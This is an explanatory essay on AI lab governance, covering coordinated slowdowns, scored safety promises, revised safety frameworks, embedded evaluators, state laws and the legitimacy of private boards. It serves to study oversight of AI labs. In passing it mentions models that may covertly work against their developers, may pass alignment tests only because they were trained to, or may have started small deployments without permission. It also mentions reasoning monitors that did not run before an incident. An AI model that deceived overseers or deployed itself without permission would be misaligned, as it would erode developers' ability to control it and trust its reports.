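A lab that slows down alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab values a slowdown by everyone at 3 and a race at 1. Racing while the others slow down is worth 2, because winning with an unsafe model is not much of a victory. Slowing down while the others race is worth −3. If *q* is the probability that all its rivals will slow down, and one defector is enough to restart the race, the lab should slow down when

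3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is at least 0.8. A lab with three rivals, each 90% likely to slow down independently, faces a *q* of only about 0.73. It races, although every lab would prefer a joint slowdown. If outside checks raised each probability to 95%, *q* would be about 0.86 and the lab would slow down. But if racing while the others slow down were worth 4, no amount of trust would be enough, and the labs would need penalties too.

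On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Their statements required almost no sacrifice, so they raise *q* only a little. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own, but would do the rest only with the whole industry. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November went slightly further than that.

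Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, but it cannot order a member to slow down or punish one that cheats. Amodei wanted the government to mediate discussions between labs, or at least issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that the labs don't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving one another confidence.

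Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They say the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer also argues that leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies could itself be catastrophic.

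American antitrust law generally requires proof of an actual agreement, and public replies to an essay look like weak evidence of one. A serious plan would be easier to challenge in court, because the labs would have to settle on terms, share evidence and penalise cheating to believe one another, and each of those steps would help a plaintiff prove that they had agreed to limit competition.

The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law binding every lab would remove most of the legal risk, and a lab would no longer need to guess its rivals' intentions. It would also give the government more power. Amodei asked Washington for help while his company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

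## How can the public check whether a lab keeps its promises?

Rival labs can judge one another's claims reasonably well because they employ people who build the same kind of systems. The public has to rely on what a company publishes and on the few outsiders it gives access to. Companies have mostly chosen for themselves how much to publish and how much access to give, though American states and the European Union are starting to require some of this.

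### What people believe

*How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that about 59% of 5,410 US adults surveyed in August 2024 had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed separately. But 62% of the adults also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, so at least a fifth had little or no confidence in either.

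Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,007 Americans in May 2025 and found that 31% trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. That question covered banks and shops as well as AI developers. In another Gallup survey that spring, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test AI for safety.

For a 2025 study, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

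None of these questions named a company, and all the surveys predate the Hugging Face attack and the resignations of autumn 2026. They also provide little evidence about credibility, because hardly any respondents could have known which promises a particular lab had kept.

### Scoring the promises

A few researchers have tried to check whether labs keep their promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and securing them against theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades each company's disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. For securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

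A zero could mean that a company has poor security or that it doesn't discuss its security in public. A company can also earn points for publishing a policy that its staff ignore.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them overall scores of between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would have scored only 52%. So these companies kept their promise to publish, but their frameworks were fairly weak by the standards of other dangerous industries.

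The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, takes a broader approach in its *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts awards grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the five other companies got Ds or worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much smarter than people. The grades depend on the panel's judgement, and the institute's campaign may affect which questions it asks. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between a C+ and an A.

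Promises with dates are easier to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later, and sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the release experimental, said it was keeping them. Outsiders could see when the model and the report came out, so the dispute was only over what counted as a release.

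### What Anthropic changed in its framework

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next tier of models to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that process model weights. About a week later it announced that it was applying that tier for the first time. The change may have been sensible, because stopping a trusted insider is very hard. But when a company changes a standard days before it has to meet it, outsiders have little reason to rely on the rest of the policy.

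The largest revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would consider a delay mainly if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy also added the regular Risk Reports and, in some cases, outside review.

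Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that the science of testing was too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, understood the reasons for the change but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

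Kaplan's argument is reasonable, since one lab's restraint achieves little in a race. But the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and got credit for it. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes more but commits to less that outsiders can hold it to.

### What OpenAI changed in its framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the four risk levels with two, "high" and "critical", and removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked, saying its usage rules would cover it. It added reports on whether safeguards work. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Steven Adler, a former employee, pointed out that OpenAI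 had also dropped a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are trained further for a particular use.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first and lists what is missing.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
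| --- | --- | --- |
| A model with "critical" capabilities | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | Work with third parties on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the weaker document. The stronger one remains in effect, but mainly as a voluntary policy. The gap shows which promises OpenAI was willing to be fined for breaking. It does not prove that OpenAI plans to ignore the rest, because a company's lawyers would prefer to put as little as possible into the version that a state can enforce.

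OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it for 17 months. The framework specified no safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Then the company found that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. It chose safeguards for Astra as it went, and said on 18 August that it would update the framework. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with recognising the problem, but objects that OpenAI was supposed to update the framework before such a model existed, not after an incident.

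Working out what a promise requires can be as hard as checking what the lab did. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, critics said that it lacked safeguards the company's safety framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two careful readers could know the same facts about the model and still disagree about whether the framework required the safeguards.

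### A second opinion on the company's own report

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain far more about its models and safeguards than a framework does, but Anthropic chooses the evidence and removes what it considers too sensitive. METR has therefore reviewed several of the reports. In a 2025 pilot, METR read the unredacted report and a critical review by Anthropic's own staff, and interviewed key employees. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report in March 2026, it also judged whether the redactions were justified, which readers can't judge from the public version alone.

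The reviewers do not always agree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August report on models it had in mid-July. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have known that the judgement was so close. But the review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had released or trained newer models by then.

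### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders who only review documents and test finished models miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, a former nonprofit that is now a company, tests whether models deceive their developers. It hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but the record of the incident supports its argument. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model its staff use.

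In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as an employee, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Six METR staff began working there the following month, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

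Their first major report shows how useful this access is. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders would have struggled to work this out from the company's products. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in response to the report (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

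Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate worry for a report on how to speed up AI research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had occurred, and list much of the evidence it could not discuss. But other experts can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

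### The four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models) will each examine one area. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

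| Evaluator | What it examines | Who controls access | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company | Anthropic, which has given six people employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and must formally confirm what employees say unless Apollo can prove it independently |
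| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | METR sets priorities within the access agreed | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the staff and each request for more access; six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about models used only internally |
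| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training problems visible inside the model | OpenAI | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

The ban on publishing about internal models is the most serious limit in the table, because the Hugging Face attack involved models that OpenAI had not released. Transluce will give its full findings to the Foundation's safety committee, so someone with the power to act should see them. It will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

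Apollo has similar rights to explain its limits, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that its staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four can read employees' internal messages. OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

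Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Both criticisms seem right. A narrow assessment can produce useful research, but an assessor who has to ask permission is poorly placed to find problems that the company hasn't noticed or would rather not discuss.

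### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is more reassuring when the evaluator had full access. Suppose, for illustration, that one company in five has broken an important safety promise. An evaluator with full access detects 90% of breaches, one who can speak only to approved staff detects half, and neither raises false alarms. If the evaluator with full access reports no breach, the chance that the company has broken such a promise falls from 20% to about 2%. If the restricted evaluator reports no breach, the chance is still about 11%.

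The calculation also assumes that an evaluator publishes whatever it finds. METR was unusually candid about why that may not happen in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot examining how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also admitted that it needs good relationships with companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stood by its conclusions, including that agents could plausibly have started small deployments without permission but could not have made them hard to shut down.

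### Who chooses and who pays?

Every evaluator in the table works at the invitation of the company it examines. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to people at the labs, and works in a building that also hosts some lab employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law.

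METR discloses its ties to Anthropic, but few people can evaluate frontier models, and most of them know one another. METR contradicted Anthropic over the warning threshold, which counts against the idea that friendship determines its findings. It differs from a bank supervisor mainly in that it cannot compel Anthropic to hand over what it asks for, though it can tell the public that the company refused.

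Evaluators can also depend on a lab for money. METR has traditionally not accepted payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to models, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to provide another team of evaluators, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but it also makes money by helping clients adopt AI, so it has little to gain from alarming them.

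Requiring all frontier developers to pay into a fund that assigns evaluators would deal with both problems. No lab could then reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

### Is there anything to audit?

An evaluator explores what a model or company might do wrong, while an auditor checks the company's conduct against a standard, such as whether staff ran the tests that its framework requires. Audits suit promises about procedure, but they can't show that the procedure was adequate, and a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

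Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't usually make precise, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that many researchers can debate it rather than having to accept an auditor's opinion.

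That is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a much weaker one to checking whether a company told its board about an incident, reported it on time or ran its monitors. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An ordinary auditor with access to the logs could have discovered that without any advance in the science.

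### What is becoming compulsory

| Rule | Timing | What large developers must do | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties to California's | An independent audit every year |
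| EU code of practice | Enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026 | Companies that sign give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each major model | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Six companies form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

SB 53 lets companies write their own promises and then makes it illegal to break them. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could still make a revision like the one of February 2026, but it would have to disclose it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes during the third quarter.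 New York's maximum for a first violation is the same, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 probably does more by making breaches public than by fining companies.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The first audits are more than a year away, which is a long time given how quickly AI is developing. The European code should give officials much more information than the American state laws do, but most of it goes to the AI Office, so European citizens have to rely on regulators to read it and act on it.

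President Trump and the companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to its first deadlines. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors will start without knowing exactly what to check. OpenAI has presented its embedded assessors as part of its commitments under the accord. The only obvious consequences for a company that missed a deadline would be embarrassment and the president's displeasure. For now, that may be enough to make firms that sell to the government and worry about regulation meet the deadlines.

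### Can anyone verify Anthropic's training delay?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

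The delay had real drawbacks for Anthropic. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. It also risked losing ground to its rivals. Investors did not seem to mind. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. Perhaps investors thought the delay would cost little, or liked the idea of a more careful company. We can't tell which from one morning's trading, especially since the essay also contained other news.

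In Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it says its model probably understates the effect slightly. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining waits, so the later run should benefit from better methods. This is consistent with Amodei's claim, which was about the delay's importance in a race between companies. Six weeks can matter a lot commercially even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from the extra work on security and alignment, which was the delay's stated purpose.

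Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects this promise to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer wholly inadequate, and Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

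Outsiders cannot confirm the training delay from public information. Anthropic had not announced a November start, so nobody could see it miss one, and a delay caused by a chip shortage or an unfinished design would have looked the same from outside. The company is now publicly traded, so a false statement by its chief executive is legally risky if investors relied on it. That risk is a reason to believe the basic facts, but a weaker reason to believe the stated motive.

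METR could check much more because its staff arrived in October, before the original start date, and could compare planning documents, computing records and the work of the reassigned employees with Amodei's account. Its two November reports came out before he announced the delay. Next time, Anthropic could tell METR in advance the planned start date and the conditions for going ahead, and let it publish whether the company had met them. Adler asked for something similar after an earlier slowdown, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

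The 14-day wait should be easier to verify, because records of who used a model, and for what, would show most breaches. An evaluator would still need to know which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. If Anthropic decides both itself after training each model, it could technically keep the promise while using a nearly identical model the next day.

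## Can private governance make such a company legitimate?

Suppose METR confirmed every detail of Anthropic's training delay. People would know that the company had kept its word, but they could still ask why a few executives in San Francisco should decide how fast such a technology arrives. People who study these companies disagree about whether any board or trust can make that power legitimate. Some think well-designed private structures are the best protection available for now. Others expect financial pressure to overcome any structure, would rather rely on committed founders, or hold that only public authorities may settle matters that affect everyone.

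### The case for private structures

Morley and colleagues, lawyers who helped draft Anthropic's Trust, share the company's view that private governance can fill a gap in the law. A company can amend its charter much faster than a legislature can pass a statute. The lawyers call the Trust "a kind of modest experiment". When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, he said in Anthropic's announcement that the world urgently needed structures that "marry private sector dynamism with civic responsibility".

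In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) goes further and argues that corporate governance already regulates AI. In *Musk v. Altman*, two founders with opposed visions of the technology fought over charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control, and neither took his case to Congress or the public. The description is fair but not very reassuring, because the most public argument yet about who should control advanced AI was decided on a filing deadline.

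There is some evidence that private overseers act when the law does not require them to. OpenAI's safety committee delayed two models and Anthropic postponed a training run, though no law required either. But private oversight depends heavily on who holds the power. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, admires Anthropic's structure as an experiment but calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

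### Why sceptics expect profit to win

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shares in a clean company trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to make it dirtier and more profitable offers $110. Every shareholder would give up the extra $10 to prevent the damage. But with a million shareholders, one person's decision to sell almost never determines whether the bid succeeds, so each feels hardly any responsibility and takes the money. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect such a bid and make the company dirtier themselves.

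The chapter argues that AI companies have defended themselves against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave valuable stakes to their employees and computing suppliers. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the company by leaving. A sale of employees' shares in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

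Start-ups pay people in shares because they have little cash, so the chapter considers other ways to raise cash. A company could sell bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Both would make it expensive to drift from the mission, but few investors want to buy them. A company could instead give staff more shares when it meets safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, and a danger may appear long after the shares have vested.

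Anthropic's listing has changed the pressures on the company. A hostile bidder cannot win control while the Trust and the founders hold the decisive votes, so Hart and Zingales's original mechanism has little effect there. The company also has far more cash to pay staff, and those who sell some of their shares will lose less from a delay. Pressure from staff may therefore ease over time, but pressure from suppliers may not, because they bought more stock alongside the offering.

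Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. Matteo Gatti (2024), reviewing his argument in the legal review journal Jotwell, explains why Tallarita thinks even a perfect contract would not help. Staff can leave a tightly constrained company for an unconstrained one and take their knowledge with them, as OpenAI's staff nearly did in 2023. A company that really could not pursue profit would also lose investors to rivals that were vague about whether they could.

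Tallarita argues in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) that shielding directors from investors is not enough, because someone must still make sure the directors keep to the mission. He wants AI companies to give outsiders both the power and a strong incentive to enforce it, much as a constitution has one branch of government check another. Companies already use financial rewards to get outsiders to serve commercial goals, but Tallarita admits that designing something similar for safety may be impossible.

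Other sceptics worry that mission overseers will do too much. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls such overseers "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves. It argues that the overseers at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. When Ben & Jerry's directors boycotted the West Bank, its parent company, Unilever, arranged for sales there to continue indefinitely. Several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers left after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman.

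Two cases are little evidence, and OpenAI's fits the argument less well. WilmerHale found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, and those researchers might have left anyway. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The complaint about accountability is harder to dismiss. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's 2023 design because a large majority of shareholders could end the Trust, but that makes the trustees answerable to investors, not the public. They were also describing Anthropic before its listing. The power to overrule the trustees apparently passed to the founders and employees when the company listed.

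### Should founders keep control?

If a mission drifts because no single shareholder feels responsible for it, giving a founder most of the votes makes one person responsible. Hart and Zingales therefore list shares with unequal votes among the protections that a public-spirited founder could adopt. Goshen and Hamdani offer a broader defence of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. They argue that entrepreneurs value control because it lets them pursue a vision as they see fit, even when others doubt it. If the vision succeeds, every investor shares in the gains, so in their view the law should protect the founder's control as well as the minority's interests.

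That argument supports founder control of a business better than founder control of a mission. Goshen and Hamdani define a vision as a strategy that the founder believes will earn above-market returns, but Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote, might have to accept lower returns to keep a promise.

Research on whether unequal voting rights add value to a company is inconclusive. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026) reports that companies with this structure are more often run by founders, but finds no sign that their chief executives stay in office longer than those at other companies. In *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, Shill (2023) objects that scholars have mostly asked whether the structure is good for investors and have overlooked its costs to society, which matter here because a founder whom nobody can outvote can harm outsiders as easily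 as protect them.

Founder control also protects a mission only while the founder believes in it. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its public benefit status after little more than a year, and no outside investor is known to have demanded this. Committed founders can hold off impatient shareholders for a long time, and their control may be a mission's best defence against pressure from the stock market. But it doesn't protect the mission from the founders' own mistakes, and it gives people outside the company no reason to accept the founders as judges of what is good for them.

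### The case for public authority

Some critics object to private governance no matter how good the company's board is. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the main conflicts over AI are between groups of people, not between humans and machines. AI systems optimise a measurable objective that someone has to choose, so he thinks the people affected by a system's decisions should have a say in that choice.

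Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, writes of "the enduring importance of external regulation" in weighing the benefits of corporate AI against its risks, and warns against letting corporations undermine that regulation. Mazzucato and Gernone (2024), in *Governments Must Shape AI's Future*, consider regulation necessary but not enough. They want governments to design systems and shape markets for the common good.

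Public control doesn't require state ownership. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes purpose trusts, so that different owners could pursue different public aims. Anthropic also uses a purpose trust, so socialists and corporate lawyers can agree on the legal form and still disagree about who should own the company and what should happen to its profits.

Supporters of private governance reply that governments can misuse AI too. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted stricter limits than an elected government did. Public authority also stops at national borders, so a law passed by Congress would give someone in Brazil no more say over an American model than Anthropic's Trust does. But American voters can replace their legislators and courts can review what officials do, while no comparable group of citizens can replace Anthropic's trustees.

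### Taking part, or getting good results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy if it reflects the will of the people it binds, expressed through their participation, and output legitimacy if its results serve their common interests. Independent central banks rely mostly on output legitimacy. Voters do not choose interest rates, but many accept the bank's right to set them as long as inflation stays low. Elected politicians usually wrote the bank's goals into law, though, and can change them.

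Suppose an AI company's board learns that a new model might help attackers shut down power grids, and delays its release for three months without consulting anyone outside the company. The decision has almost no input legitimacy, because neither the customers waiting for the model nor the people who depend on the grids had a say. It may have output legitimacy if the danger was real and the company used the three months to reduce it.

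Outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether the board has decided well. Suppose it correctly estimates a 5% chance that an immediate release would cause $100 billion of damage, and that a delay would remove this risk but cost users $2 billion. Delay is the better choice because it avoids an expected loss of $5 billion. But in 19 cases out of 20 the release would have done no damage, and the public would see only the $2 billion cost. The board will therefore usually look too cautious when it decides well and sensible when it gambles. This means that, at least before a disaster, it cannot earn acceptance from its record as a central bank can. It has to let others check its reasoning, so outside evaluators matter for legitimacy as well as credibility.

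Releasing the model would have had no more input legitimacy, and it would have exposed people to a danger they had not accepted. The lack of consultation is therefore a weaker objection to a delay than to a release. A short delay also gives public officials time to step in, and the company can reverse it. A privately governed company can reasonably claim the right to make that kind of decision for a while. Its claim weakens the longer people go without something they need, such as a tool for finding flaws in hospital software. Good results alone do not give a company a permanent right to decide how much danger other people face.

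### Asking the public

Both companies have tried to add some public participation. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One winner, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Participants described the values behind their answers and judged which values were wiser. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

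OpenAI had said from the start that the experiments would not bind it, at least for the time being. It set up a team to continue the work, and in August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. The team compared their preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI then changed the document in response, but it chose which of the suggested changes to adopt and rejected some.

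Anthropic ran its experiment in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. They asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them using Polis, an online platform. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a constitution that overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, then trained one model on each. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than the model trained on Anthropic's, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

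That model was a research project, but Anthropic later made a real, if small, change by adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The researchers also left out statements that divided the participants, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, even though those are the questions people most need a legitimate way to decide.

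All these exercises were about how a model should behave. None let the public decide whether a company should train, release or delay a model, the decisions that give its board power. More recently, Anthropic invited people to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to show its work as it addressed them. That may influence what the company studies, but it doesn't give the public any power over those decisions either.

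A few hundred randomly chosen citizens could decide in advance how much risk would justify delaying a new model, since they could hardly review the model itself in a week. The board could then apply their answer when deciding whether to release it. The company would have to commit beforehand to following that answer.

### Does competition leave boards any freedom?

Much of the disagreement is about how far a company can fall behind its rivals and survive. Fried and Reiter argue that when an overseer gives up a profitable opportunity, a rival with no overseer will take it, so overseeing one or two companies does society little good. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the research group GovAI largely accepted that reasoning and thought an honest limit was better than a promise the company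 would not keep. GovAI also warned that many developers had modelled their own frameworks on Anthropic's.

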